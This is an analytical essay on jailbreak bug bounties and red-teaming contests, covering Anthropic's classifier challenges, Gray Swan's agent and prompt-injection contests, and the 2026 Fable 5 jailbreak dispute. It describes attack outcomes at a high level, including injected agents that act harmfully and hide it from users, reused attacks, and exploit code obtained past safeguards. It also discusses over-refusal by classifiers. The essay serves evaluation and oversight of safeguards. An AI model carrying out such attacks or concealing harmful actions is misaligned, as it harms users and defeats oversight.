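Selecting participants is even harder for biology programmes, because a good participant must be able to get past the safeguards and judge whether the answer is useful. A web bug hunter may get a fluent answer that is scientifically worthless, while a biologist may recognise a dangerous answer but not know how to get one. Anthropic makes this easier by supplying the questions and grading the answers itself, but participants who can't judge the answers will still find it hard to tell whether they are making progress.

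Secrecy also makes it harder for new people to learn. Eighteen of the 24 people Akgul and colleagues interviewed learned from published bug reports, yet hunters gave little weight to whether their own programme allowed publication. A single programme that forbids publication can therefore attract people who learned from reports about other companies. If nearly every programme that pays for jailbreaks is secret, people have few accepted reports to learn from.

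Fear of legal action keeps other people out. Sixteen interviewees said that bounties without a safe harbour were risky, six wouldn't consider joining one, and eight could recall legal action against a hunter. But hunters rated legal threats as the second-least serious of 16 challenges, probably because they avoid companies that might sue them. A survey of active hunters would also miss people who were too afraid to take part at all.

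AI testers also worry about losing their accounts. In the developer's logs, a tester who asks a chatbot for a toxin in fifty different ways looks a lot like someone who wants the toxin. If the developer suspends her, she may lose a tool she uses every day for work. Participants whom a developer has accepted and given special access face less risk, but a curious user who hasn't applied to any programme has to guess how the company will react. Piao and colleagues note that critics have faulted AI vendors for not offering safe harbours for security research. The risk of suspension presumably deters cautious people with something to lose more than people with throwaway accounts.

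### When the hunters use AI

AI tools are changing who can send a report, and perhaps who takes part. Even before these tools were common, hunters copied one another. Four of the people Akgul and colleagues interviewed said a published bug could be reproduced in other programmes, and one described everybody taking the same attack from a report and trying it elsewhere. An AI agent can quickly try an attack on hundreds of websites, and it can also write a convincing report about a flaw that doesn't exist.

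The extra work falls first on the people who triage reports. Suppose a team can check 50 reports a week and receives 40, of which 10 are valid. AI tools then add 60 more a week, of which 5 are valid. The company now receives 15 valid reports a week, but the team can still check only 50 of the 100 that arrive. If it takes them in order, it confirms an average of 7.5 valid reports a week, down from 10, and the queue grows by 50 every week. After ten weeks, someone who reports a serious flaw has to wait another ten for an answer, and slow replies were already what hunters disliked most.

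Nonsensical reports are likely to hurt small projects more than large companies. Ayala, Ngo and Garcia (2024) studied maintainers of open-source software who receive reports through huntr, a bounty platform. Many such maintainers have no background in security. An experienced security engineer may spot a nonsensical report in a minute, but a volunteer might spend an evening trying to reproduce it.

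Human hunters also lose out when AI tools find real flaws, because more of the hunters' own reports are then duplicates. Suppose a hunter needs 40 hours to find a flaw worth $1,000, and one in five of the flaws she finds has already been reported and earns her nothing. She makes an average of $20 an hour. If AI agents raise the share of duplicates to three in five, she makes $10. She could get back to $20 by using the same tools to find each flaw in 20 hours. The loss therefore falls mainly on people who can't use the tools well or can't afford them.

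Beginners probably have the most to lose from bug-finding agents. Three interviewees told Akgul and colleagues that duplicates were mainly a problem for people who went after easy bugs, which are the ones newcomers practise on. An agent that finds all the easy bugs within a day of a programme's launch leaves beginners with nothing to find at their level. Hunters who let the agent do the searching may also learn less and enjoy the work less, and learning and enjoyment were its second and third most important benefits.

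Programmes have reacted by making reports harder to submit. Mozilla requires a reproducible test case, while Microsoft may remove people who send in many unchecked reports. Mozilla's approach seems fairer because it depends on the evidence rather than on who submitted it. A programme that relies on hunters' past records will keep out some machine-written nonsense, but also beginners who have found real problems.

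Jailbreak programmes need somewhat different defences. The security researchers Longpre and colleagues consulted expected many reports that differed only slightly in the prompt or the output. They suggested software that detects when two reports mean nearly the same thing, since a search for identical text would miss most of these. Some also wanted to submit demonstrations that the recipient could run, so that staff could test a claimed jailbreak many times without relying on a well-written description. Vetting participants is less of a defence than it seems, because an accepted participant can still leave an agent rewording prompts overnight.

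Triage staff can reduce some of the ill feeling with little effort. Four hunters told Akgul and colleagues that when a company marked their report as a duplicate, being added to the original report helped, even without a reward, because they could see that the company wasn't lying. As AI tools make duplicates more common, more hunters will want that proof. With jailbreaks, however, the original report may contain a method that still works, so the developer would have to show that the earlier report exists without revealing its contents.

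## Prize contests: what a count of jailbreaks says about how common they are

Prize contests can provide some of the information about failed attempts that bounty totals leave out. The organiser usually hosts the target system and can log what participants send, which provides at least some record of the effort behind each jailbreak.

### Two contests at Anthropic

Anthropic's invitation-only bounty of 2024 tested a prototype safeguard classifier. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) reports that 800 people applied and Anthropic invited 405. Only 183 were active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. Together they spent an estimated 4,720 hours on the task (90 percent confidence interval: 3,242 to 7,417). The estimate may be too high, because the researchers calibrated it with participants' reports of their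 own hours.

Participants tried to get a model to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. An answer counted if its score for detail was at least half that of answers from a model without safeguards. The reward rose with the number of questions answered.

None of the 113 reports contained answers to all ten questions, so Anthropic concluded that nobody had found a universal jailbreak. It still paid about $95,000, mostly for partial successes. Nine reports contained answers to more than six questions. When Sharma and colleagues required answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report had more than five.

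In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public jailbreaking challenge with eight questions about chemical weapons. Anthropic's web post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports 339 participants, more than 300,000 chats and about 3,700 hours of effort. Four individuals or teams got past all eight. Anthropic judged one of their methods universal and another borderline, and paid the four a total of $55,000.

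The number of participants is probably too low. A graph in the post shows 339 people passing the first question, which suggests that Anthropic left out anyone who tried that question and failed. The number of hours is approximate, since Jan Leike, an Anthropic researcher, gave the same 3,700 hours when he announced the first success on 9 February, before the challenge ended.

### Larger contests for AI agents

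Gray Swan, a security company, runs contests in which people try to make AI agents break their rules. In one simulated setting, a medical assistant must not reveal one patient's records to another. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes a contest held from 8 March to 6 April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models, and more than 62,000 succeeded.

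A later contest, with $40,000 in prizes, covered only prompt injection. An attempt succeeded only if the agent did something harmful and hid it from the user in its reply. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report 8,648 successes in 271,588 attempts by 464 people.

Gray Swan relaunched its contest platform on 20 October 2026 with a $300,000 competition, according to *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest* (Kahn, 2026). Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI sponsored it, and Gray Swan planned to release new scenarios each week until 2 November. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes the targets as "production agent harnesses", the software that connects a model to its tools in a real product.

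The number of successes in this competition would be hard to compare with the earlier 8,648. The prizes are more than seven times larger, which should attract more effort. But Gray Swan's chief executive, Matt Fredrikson, told Kahn that setting up attacks on agents takes much more technical expertise than fooling a chatbot did, and that fewer people are now able and willing to do it. As with Google's bug counts, the total could change without the agents becoming any more or less secure.

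The DEF CON contest counted systematic violations of the OLMo model's documentation, which the organisers had deliberately filled with claims that McGregor and colleagues call "intentionally lofty and unachievable". This was a good way to give participants something to find, but the number of flaws then depended partly on how ambitious the documentation's claims were, so a developer that promised less could have had fewer reported flaws with the same model.

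| Contest | Participants | Recorded effort | Successes | Prize money |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2024, by invitation | 183 active | About 4,720 hours | No universal jailbreak in 113 reports | About $95,000 paid |
| DEF CON, August 2024 | 495 | Two days | At most 14 awards of $500 for systematic flaws, from 200 reports | $7,400 paid |
| Anthropic, February 2025, public | 339 | About 3,700 hours | Four passed all questions, one with a universal jailbreak | $55,000 paid |
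| Gray Swan, March to April 2025 | Almost 2,000 | About 1.8 million attempts | Over 62,000 | $171,800 offered |
| Gray Swan, prompt injection | 464 | 271,588 attempts | 8,648 | $40,000 offered |

The limit of 14 for DEF CON is $7,400 divided by $500, rounded down. The real number must be lower, because some of the money went to $50 awards for single prompts.

### What a count of zero rules out

Suppose that participants find universal jailbreaks at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance that they find none in T hours is

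e^(−λT)

The chance of no finds drops to 5 percent when λT is about 3. A contest with no finds therefore gives a 95 percent upper bound on the rate of about 3/T per hour. If the true rate were higher than that, a contest of the same length would end with no finds less than 5 percent of the time.

For a contest of 1,000 hours, the upper bound is 0.003 finds per hour, which allows up to 30 expected finds in 10,000 hours of later effort by equally skilled people. The true rate could also be zero, so the result is consistent with a system that nobody will ever break and with one that somebody will break soon after release.

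Participants spent 4,720 hours testing Anthropic's system in 2024, which gives an upper bound of about one universal jailbreak per 1,600 hours. At the low end of the confidence interval for hours, the bound is about one per 1,100. For a bound of one per 100,000 hours, participants would have to search for 300,000 hours without finding any, about 64 times as long as they did.

Participants found no universal jailbreak in 4,720 hours in 2024 and one in 3,700 hours in 2025, a difference that could easily be due to chance. If universal jailbreaks turned up once every 3,700 hours on average, a contest as long as the first would still have about a 28 percent chance of producing none. The two contests also used different questions and classifiers, so comparing them would be a poor test of whether the safeguards had got worse, even if the difference were larger.

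### Finds don't arrive at a constant rate

The February challenge is evidence against the assumption of a constant rate. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, and then four people did in the last two. If participants spent equal time on each day, the rule for zero finds gives an upper bound of 1.2 expected passes for the last two days. At that bound, the probability of four or more passes is about 3 percent.

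The late rush likely has several causes. Participants had to work through eight questions, and the earlier ones probably taught them things that helped with the later ones. Anthropic also didn't announce the prizes until the third day, when it offered $10,000 to the first person to pass every question and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Some people may not have tried seriously until then. Daily totals of hours would help separate these explanations.

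Gray Swan's results look more like a constant success rate. Dziemian and colleagues found that the number of successes against each model rose roughly in proportion to the number of attempts. For several models, however, successes rose faster between about 4,000 and 9,000 attempts, perhaps because participants had discovered methods that worked and began reusing them.

Because of such reuse, the count of successes also exaggerates the number of separate discoveries. Dziemian and colleagues identified a group of 63 very similar attacks, all submitted by one participant, that worked in 21 scenarios and against nine models. Gray Swan might have counted these as one success if it had counted methods.

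The rate can also fall over time in an ordinary bounty, as Maillart and colleagues found. A developer may repair the system during the attacks, which Anthropic deliberately avoided in the February challenge. So a rate calculated from one week of attacks is a weak basis for predicting the following year.

### An hour of whose time?

The rule also treats every hour as equally likely to produce a jailbreak, whoever spends it. Suppose beginners spend 950 of a contest's 1,000 hours and experts spend the other 50. If nobody finds a universal jailbreak, the upper bound for experts is 3/50, or 0.06 per hour, which is 20 times the bound for the contest as a whole. The expected number of finds in 10,000 later hours of expert work could then be as high as 600, rather than 30.

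Skill seems to vary enormously among participants. Dziemian and colleagues say that a small number of skilled participants had a disproportionate influence on their results. Such people are also hard to identify in advance. Kahn reports that the top performer on Gray Swan's original platform was a lawyer from Melbourne. Anthropic chose its invited participants partly for their red-teaming experience, which probably raised the average skill level, but participants needed to make only 15 queries to count as active.

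A contest could separately report the hours spent by its strongest participants, as judged by their results in previous contests. If fifty people who had all beaten similar safeguards found no jailbreaks, that would be much more reassuring than if members of the general public found none in the same number of hours.

Real attackers may have advantages that participants lack, such as automation tools, which the 2025 contest rules in Gray Swan's *UK AISI Agent Red-Teaming Challenge* banned. On the other hand, Anthropic's automatic grader told participants whether an answer contained enough detail. Anthropic points out that someone who wanted to use the answers would have to test them by following the instructions, which is much harder and slower. Because these differences have opposite effects, it isn't obvious whether the contest rate is too high or too low for attackers.

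### Rewards affect where people look

In the 2025 contest, Gray Swan split $45,000 among successful attacks, up to a limit on how many counted. In an example from the rules, $15,000 is divided among 3,000 successful attacks, at $5 each. Another $86,000 went to leaderboards, which gave no extra points for breaking the same model twice in the same scenario. Participants who wanted to climb the leaderboard therefore had reason to look for the easiest target they hadn't yet broken.

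The overall success rate can change with how participants divide their attempts among models, even if every model stays the same. Suppose attacks succeed 1 percent of the time against one model and 9 percent against another. If participants divide their attempts equally, the overall rate is 5 percent. If they make three-quarters of their attempts against the second model, it is 7 percent.

Gray Swan partly offset this with a $300 bonus for the first person to break a given model in every scenario of a round, which gave people a reason to persist with the stronger models. It also hid the models' names. These choices made sense for finding a wide range of failures, but the overall rate still depends on which targets participants chose, so the rates for individual models are more useful.

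The size of the reward can also affect when people stop. Sharma and colleagues note that participants could get paid after extracting half the detail an unprotected model would give, and might have found stronger attacks with more incentive. A hunter might keep a universal jailbreak to herself if she thought it was worth more than the top reward of $15,000. It would then be missing from a count of submitted reports, although the organiser might notice the successful messages in its logs.

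### The judge's definition

Anthropic's 2024 count of zero universal jailbreaks depended on several decisions about what to count. Sharma and colleagues excluded one report that had seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, after tracing it to an error in the set-up that let through some text after a classifier had flagged it. Excluding it was reasonable for a test of the classifiers, but a user of the same system would still have received the dangerous text, so the contest arguably found one universal jailbreak of the system as a whole.

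Sharma and colleagues found that participants behind many of the best reports had exploited the automatic grader more than they had beaten the safeguards. A long answer could score points for mentioning many technical details, even when it was much less useful than the unprotected model's answer. The nine reports with answers to more than six questions may therefore overstate how much dangerous help participants got.

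The automatic grader in the public challenge also made mistakes. Anthropic calculated that a better grader would have changed 0.26 percent of all grading decisions. This share is small, but with only four complete successes, one wrong decision could have changed the count by a quarter. Anthropic regraded the answers of the two people who had passed the seventh question but not the eighth.

A strict classifier can also keep the count low by blocking harmless requests. The 2024 prototype would have refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. A system that refused everything would have no jailbreaks in any contest, so a count of zero means little unless the organiser also reports how often the system refuses legitimate users. Gray Swan set aside $10,000 of its 2025 prizes for people who found unnecessary refusals.

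### Finding a failure is different from measuring its rate

A contest is a good way to find out whether a failure exists, because one convincing example is enough. To measure how often the failure occurs, an organiser must first decide what to divide the number of failures by.

The results of the 2025 Gray Swan contest give at least three different rates. Every model failed at least once in every scenario, which is a rate of 100 percent. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* reports an average success rate of 12.7 percent across user sessions. Dividing the 62,000 successes by the 1.8 million attempts gives about 3.4 percent. All three are correct, but each on its own could give a reader a very different idea of how vulnerable the agents were.

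The later contest has the same problem. About 3.2 percent of attempts succeeded, compared with 12.8 percent of the attacks that participants submitted for judging. Participants could see an agent's response before deciding whether to submit, so the second figure leaves out many obvious failures.

Dziemian and colleagues report that 0.5 percent of attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5, the strongest model in the contest, but participants still broke it in 13 of 37 scenarios, or 35 percent. The second figure is more useful to a company that wants to know whether its agent can ever fail in one of these settings.

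Neither figure is the rate at which agents fail in ordinary use. In *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (2026), Dziemian warns that 0.5 percent may sound acceptable, but deployed agents can process thousands of inputs a day. Hardly any of those inputs will be attacks, though. If an agent reads 1,000 items a day and one is an attack with a 0.5 percent chance of working, the agent will fail about once every 200 days, whereas applying the 0.5 percent to every item would predict five failures a day.

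The risk is larger if attackers reuse successful methods. Dziemian and colleagues took 2,679 attacks that had worked against at least one model and retried them on every model. The success rate rose from 0.5 to 2.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5, and from 8.5 to 45 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They call the contest results an upper bound on vulnerability to a single attack, because participants could see far more of the agent's situation than a real attacker usually can. But "upper bound" seems too strong, because the contest average includes thousands of failed experiments, and an attacker who copied a proven method under the same conditions could do much better.

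It is easier to measure how often safeguards inconvenience ordinary users than how common jailbreaks are. Anthropic ran an improved version of its classifiers on 5,000 randomly chosen Claude.ai conversations and found that refusals rose by 0.38 percentage points, a difference too small to distinguish from chance. Nobody can draw a similar sample of future jailbreak attempts, because there is no list of them.

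A fixed set of attacks can still be useful for comparing two defences. Of 10,000 jailbreak prompts that Anthropic generated, 86 percent succeeded against its model alone and 4.4 percent succeeded when the improved classifiers were added. This is good evidence that the classifiers blocked attacks of those kinds, but we can't use it to estimate how many new attacks people will invent, as the February challenge soon showed.

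Even a success rate measured on a fixed set of prompts needs a comparison with an unprotected system. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a random sample of prompts from the 2024 bounty, only about 16 percent succeeded against a model with no safety training. Participants had often changed the questions so much to get past the safeguards that the answers were no longer very harmful. With both classifiers running, the success rate was 0.5 percent. The classifiers therefore made a big difference, but someone who saw only the 0.5 percent might overestimate it, because about 84 percent of the prompts failed even against the unprotected model.

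### Two accounts of the same week

Anthropic wrote that its system had "resisted" attempts for five of the seven days. The Decoder (2025), an AI news site, described the same event by saying that someone had bypassed all the security mechanisms within just six days. Neither statement gives readers much idea of how hard the safeguards were to beat.

The Decoder also reported Leike's statement that, as of 9 February, nobody had found a universal jailbreak. Anthropic announced one four days later, so the report is out of date on the most important result of the challenge.

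HackerOne's *How Anthropic’s Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* gives the full result but presents it favourably, saying that participants identified areas for Anthropic to re-examine "while validating where guardrails remained effective". HackerOne helped to run the challenge and sells access to testers, so it benefits when a contest looks useful and the customer looks responsible. Gray Swan has a different commercial interest because it sells security products, and its announcement that "no model was immune" ends by inviting readers to book a demonstration of them.

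No model was immune, but that would probably be true of almost any large contest with current models. It is more useful to know that the weakest model failed 17 times as often per attempt as the strongest, which a headline about immunity would leave out. The strongest model's 0.5 percent failure rate is also incomplete on its own, because that model still failed in a third of the scenarios.

Organisers can make both mistakes less likely by publishing the attempts along with the successes. For Anthropic's 2024 bounty, a fair short summary might read as follows:

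The 183 active participants spent roughly 4,700 hours and reported no universal jailbreak. We excluded one apparent success because of a set-up error. Nine reports contained partially detailed answers to at least seven of the ten questions. Despite the count of zero, people of similar skill might find a universal jailbreak as often as once every 1,600 hours of effort. The system refused about 44 percent of ordinary traffic.

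Sharma and colleagues published nearly everything needed to write such a summary, which is much more than most bounty programmes do. A breakdown of hours by day and by level of experience would improve it. The organiser should define success before the contest begins and disclose any change to the definition or the rewards during it. At DEF CON, for example, a total that combined the first day's single prompts with the second day's systematic flaws would have been almost meaningless.

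Publishing the time of each success would also help. If all the jailbreaks come near the end, as they did in February, a longer contest would probably have produced more. The organiser can do all of this without revealing how any jailbreak worked.

### Effects on what people believe

None of these contest papers or announcements measured what people believed about AI safety before and after hearing the results. The surveys of bounty hunters don't help here, because they asked about motives and working conditions. Anthropic's account and The Decoder's gave readers different messages, but some readers may have ignored the headline or already known enough to discount it.

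News of a bounty might reassure people that a company takes safety seriously, or it might alert them to failures they hadn't thought about. A report of one jailbreak might persuade the public that safeguards are useless, while an expert who never expected them to be perfect might be impressed that it took 3,700 hours. These are guesses, but they would be fairly inexpensive to test.

Researchers could randomly assign people to read one of three accounts of the February challenge. The first would say that the system resisted attacks for five days, the second would say that someone broke it within six, and the third would give the hours, participants and results. Everyone would estimate how many universal jailbreaks similar participants would find in another 10,000 hours. One find in 3,700 hours suggests an answer of about three, although if the rate were constant, anything from nearly zero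 to 15 would fit the data. If the first group's typical answer was zero and the second group's was 500, that would be good evidence that the wording had misled both groups.

Repeating the experiment with security researchers would show whether experts make this mistake too. They might, since knowing how jailbreaks work is different from knowing how to interpret a count of them.

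## A case in public: the bounty claim for Claude Fable 5

In June 2026, a bounty result of zero became part of a dispute between Anthropic and the US government. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June, along with Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards. The model was so good at hacking that Anthropic gave Mythos 5 only to a small group of organisations that defend software and infrastructure. Anyone could use Fable 5, but safeguard classifiers screened its traffic. When they flagged a request about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry, an older, weaker model, Claude Opus 4.8, answered instead.

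In the launch post, Anthropic said that an external bug bounty had "produced no universal jailbreaks in over 1,000 hours of testing". It also said that Britain's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief test, and that preventing them completely was probably impossible. Anthropic hoped to make universal jailbreaks so slow and costly that it could catch people before they used one on a large scale.

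The launch post's sentence about the bounty leaves out what participants found. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, the system card (Anthropic's longer report on its tests) reported about 100,000 attempts in total and two jailbreaks that worked on specific tasks. That averages 100 attempts an hour, so many were probably small variations or generated by software.

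Finding no universal jailbreaks in 1,000 hours is also consistent with an average rate of about one every 330 hours. After the launch, 2,000 people trying for half an hour each would have matched the bounty's total hours in an evening.

### A public claim and a private report

Soon after the launch, a well-known jailbreaker who calls himself Pliny the Liberator announced that he had "liberated" Fable 5. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that he published screenshots as evidence and claimed to have obtained useful information on subjects including cybersecurity, chemistry and explosives. Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. It said some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and the rest contained only general information that was already public. It also said a wider review of recent usage had found no sign of anyone getting past the safeguards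 to produce dangerous content.

Outsiders can't check which model wrote the text in a screenshot, but Anthropic can check its logs. Anthropic's account therefore rests on better evidence than Pliny's, although the company also had more to lose. Opus 4.8 may have answered some of the requests after a classifier flagged them, but SecurityWeek doesn't report whether Anthropic said so.

The two sides also used the word "jailbreak" differently. Anthropic's spokesperson reserved it for methods that get past the core safeguards and give meaningful help with something like a sophisticated cyberattack. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) defined jailbreaks as techniques that bypass a model's safeguards, which include its trained refusals, and had a category for minor jailbreaks. Under that definition, any technique that got Pliny past Fable 5's refusals could count as a minor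 jailbreak.

Meanwhile, researchers at Amazon had found another way past the safeguards. The newsletter article *Investor and Informant* reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and other officials about it on the evening of 11 June, and that at least five other companies contacted the administration that day or the next. Amazon is Anthropic's largest investor and main cloud provider, but it also sells competing models, so its motives are hard to guess.

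It isn't clear why Amazon was testing Fable 5. Financial Express' *How an Amazon warning likely triggered US crackdown on Anthropic’s AI model* reports that Politico's source said the government had asked Amazon for feedback on the model. Kahn (2026), writing in Fortune, could not establish the reason, or when Amazon first told Anthropic.

At 5:21 pm on 12 June, Anthropic received an order barring all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 or Mythos 5. The company had no reliable way to check its users' nationality immediately, so it switched both models off for everyone.

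### What the government relied on

The government's letter gave no details of its security concern, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic said it had received only verbal evidence of one narrow jailbreak and had reviewed a report it believed to be the basis of the order. On 30 June it confirmed that the report was Amazon's. The researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

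Some accounts instead blame Pliny. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, calls Pliny's post the proximate cause of the order. But Hall wrote two weeks before Anthropic named Amazon's report, and Kahn's reporting also points to Amazon. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat* says both claims reportedly alarmed officials, so Pliny's may have added to the pressure.

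The government's reasoning is mostly known from anonymous sources. CyberScoop reports that officials thought foreign adversaries could do whatever American researchers had done. According to Financial Express, Semafor reported that the government suspected a group linked to China had already used Amazon's method. This would be a much stronger reason to act than the existence of a jailbreak alone, but Semafor could not say what the suspicion was based on. Anthropic disputed the suspicion and said officials had never raised it with the company.

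The sources also disagree about how much warning Anthropic had. Officials told the Wall Street Journal that they had spent nearly 24 hours trying to persuade the company to withdraw the model voluntarily. A source familiar with Anthropic's position told Fortune that the company suddenly got 90 minutes to remove it and had heard nothing beforehand about a national security threat. The 90 minutes may have been an ultimatum at the end of the talks, but the accounts would still differ on what officials had told Anthropic.

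Politics may also have played a part. Kahn cites an Axios report in which an unnamed source suggested that Anthropic had worsened tensions by asking Katie Moussouris to review Amazon's findings. The administration reportedly considered her a "radical Democrat".

### Whether the finding justified the order

Anthropic mainly argued that the jailbreak was narrow, exposing only one kind of behaviour. It also tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same vulnerabilities. Every model it tested could produce the same exploit demonstration, including the much smaller and cheaper Claude Haiku 4.5. Anthropic said that applying the government's standard to every developer would essentially stop new releases.

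Moussouris, the bug bounty specialist who helped launch Hack the Pentagon, went further and argued in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, published by her company, Luta Security, that the behaviour in the report was not a bypass. She said that defenders need a model that can repair flaws in code and test the repairs, and that a model that can't do this is worse at defence. She believed she was the only outside expert who had read the report. Anthropic was not paying her, according to an Atlantic article that Willison (2026) quotes, but it had chosen her as the reviewer.

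About 100 security professionals signed an open letter asking the government to lift the controls, arguing that other models, including Chinese ones, could do similar work. The letter is useful evidence about what security professionals can already do with AI, but weaker evidence about Amazon's report, which Moussouris says her fellow signatories had not read.

Anthropic's description of the finding as routine defensive work doesn't fully fit its own rules. In a later post about its safeguards, Anthropic listed exploit development among the activities it tries to block in Fable 5, and Amazon's researchers had obtained one exploit demonstration. The safeguards therefore seem to have let through something they were meant to stop, even if an attacker could have got the same thing from Haiku.

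An official might reasonably have worried that if one team found a hole within days of the launch, other teams might find worse ones. Anthropic answered that it had deliberately set the classifiers to block many harmless requests, as a safety margin around the dangerous ones. Someone who gets slightly past the classifiers then reaches only material in the margin. This is a good argument if the hole doesn't extend beyond that margin, but one report can't establish whether it does.

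*Fable 5-safe-v2-final-final*, a newsletter commentary of 2 July, gives another reason to expect the classifiers to hold up better against serious attacks. A clever prompt might get one forbidden answer, but taking over a company's network can involve dozens of steps, and the attacker has to avoid detection at each one. The commentary is sceptical that the concerns about Fable 5 were well-founded, but gives the government some benefit of the doubt for acting on urgent information from a company it trusted.

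### The return of Fable 5

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic restored access to Fable 5 the next day. Anthropic had trained a new classifier that it said blocked the technique in Amazon's report in over 99 percent of cases. It also said that researchers at the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had tested the old and new safeguards and agreed that both were extraordinarily strong. *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* (Poireault, 2026) also attributes this judgement to Anthropic.

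The 99 percent figure is for one technique, and Anthropic's post doesn't give the number of trials. The figure is good evidence that the company dealt with the report, but little evidence about other jailbreaks.

The repair also made the model less useful. Anthropic admitted that the new classifier would flag more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. The safeguards had triggered in fewer than 5 percent of sessions at launch, but the company gave no updated figure.

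Moussouris had predicted that nobody could meaningfully fix the behaviour and that trying would only weaken the model for defenders. She said in Luta Security's *Fable 5 Is Back, But We're Still Slowing Down Defenders* that this had happened. She seems to have been right that defenders would get a weaker model. But Anthropic did block the technique, so her prediction about the fix holds only if a fix that also blocks useful work doesn't count as meaningful.

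### Eleven old jailbreaks and no universal ones

Hall's article gives another measure of Fable 5's safeguards. He writes for 0din, which runs a bounty for failures in several companies' AI models and keeps a catalogue of known jailbreaks that it tests on each new model. Hall reports that 130 of the jailbreaks worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5.

This looks like a big improvement, but Hall says the suspension cut testing of Fable 5 short. He calls 11 a minimum and expects it to rise. He doesn't say what share of the catalogue 0din had tried by then. If it had tried half, and the other half worked equally often, the full count would have been about 22, still far below 91.

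Hall's article also leaves out the size of the catalogue, the subjects of the jailbreaks and the definition of "worked", so an answer from Opus 4.8 after a classifier had intervened may or may not have counted. Old jailbreaks are also an easier test than new ones, because the developer may already have trained against them. 0din sells a scanner that checks models for known attacks, and the article advertises it, so the company benefits if readers believe that every new model needs checking. But the article's praise for Anthropic's progress makes it more credible than a simple sales pitch.

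These results can all be true at once, because they count different things:

| Test of Fable 5 | What it counts | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Bounty before launch | Universal jailbreaks in about 1,000 hours | 0 |
| Same bounty, system card figures from SC Media | Jailbreaks for specific tasks | 2 |
| Outside partner of Anthropic | Harmful single cyber requests that the model complied with, including under 30 public jailbreak techniques | 0 |
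| Automated attacks by Anthropic | Success rate on short and mostly simple hacking tasks | 5.4% (56.6% for Opus 4.8) |
| Catalogue test by 0din | Known jailbreaks that still worked | At least 11 |
| Amazon's report | Reported ways past the cyber safeguards | 1 |

Eleven old jailbreaks could work on a model without any of them being universal. The outside partner's result of zero is also compatible with 0din's 11, since 0din may have used different techniques or asked about other subjects. Even in Anthropic's own automated test, the safeguards sometimes failed on simple tasks. Amazon's discovery was therefore consistent with what Anthropic had published at launch.

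Other claims do conflict, over whether Fable 5 wrote all the answers that Pliny attributed to it and whether a group linked to China used Amazon's method. The public has seen too little evidence to settle these disputes, and more careful definitions won't settle them.

### A severity scale for jailbreaks

After the suspension, Anthropic argued that developers and governments needed a common way to rate how severe a jailbreak is, like the one software security already has for ordinary vulnerabilities. In early July, it published a draft it had been working on with partners, which it had earlier said included Amazon, Microsoft and Google. The draft proposes a Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale from CJS-0 (informational) through low, medium and high to CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below.

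The assessor scores a jailbreak on four questions and adds up the scores:

- **Capability gain:** how far does it take attackers beyond the tools they already have?
- **Breadth:** how many different attacks or targets does it work for?
- **Ease of weaponization:** how little effort and skill does it take to turn the method into a working attack?
- **Discoverability:** how easily could an attacker get hold of the method?

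If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated CJS-0. Otherwise the total score sets a minimum level, which the assessor can raise, for instance if the jailbreak exposes a critical flaw in widely deployed software or if no repair is likely soon.

Anthropic illustrates the first question with Log4Shell, a serious vulnerability that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to discover it then would have been severe, assuming no other tool could find it. Today the same jailbreak would be CJS-0 because every scanner detects Log4Shell. By the same reasoning, Amazon's finding would seem to be CJS-0 if Anthropic is right that much weaker models could do the same things.

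This is a sensible way to decide which reports deserve an urgent response, but a lower score doesn't always mean less danger. Suppose Fable 5 is the only public model that can find a certain class of flaw, and a jailbreak unlocks this ability. A rival then releases an equally capable model with no safeguards. The Fable 5 jailbreak's score falls because attackers no longer need it, although they are now better off. A government that cares about the total risk would need to look at more than individual jailbreak scores.

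Secrecy also affects the score. A method that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted finder keeps confidential, can get zero for discoverability, while a published one gets full marks. This reflects the immediate risk fairly well, but a jailbreak's severity could rise suddenly if someone leaked the method. Scoring this way also gives developers another reason to require non-disclosure agreements.

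The company whose product failed may do the rating, as in an ordinary bounty. It can't lower the final level, but it could still score itself leniently on each of the four questions. A common scale would be more useful in a dispute like the one in June if someone both sides trusted did the scoring.

### The new reporting programme

Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne where researchers can submit possible cyber jailbreaks of Fable 5, whereas the company's standing bounty for universal jailbreaks concerns biology. Neither post announcing the HackerOne programme mentions a reward. Unless the programme's rules offer one, it is closer to a vulnerability disclosure policy than to a bug bounty.

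The company said it was also setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports around the clock, and promised to start work on preliminary defences as soon as it confirmed a jailbreak of the most severe class. These measures might have helped with a report like Amazon's, but they would not have stopped Amazon from also calling the government.

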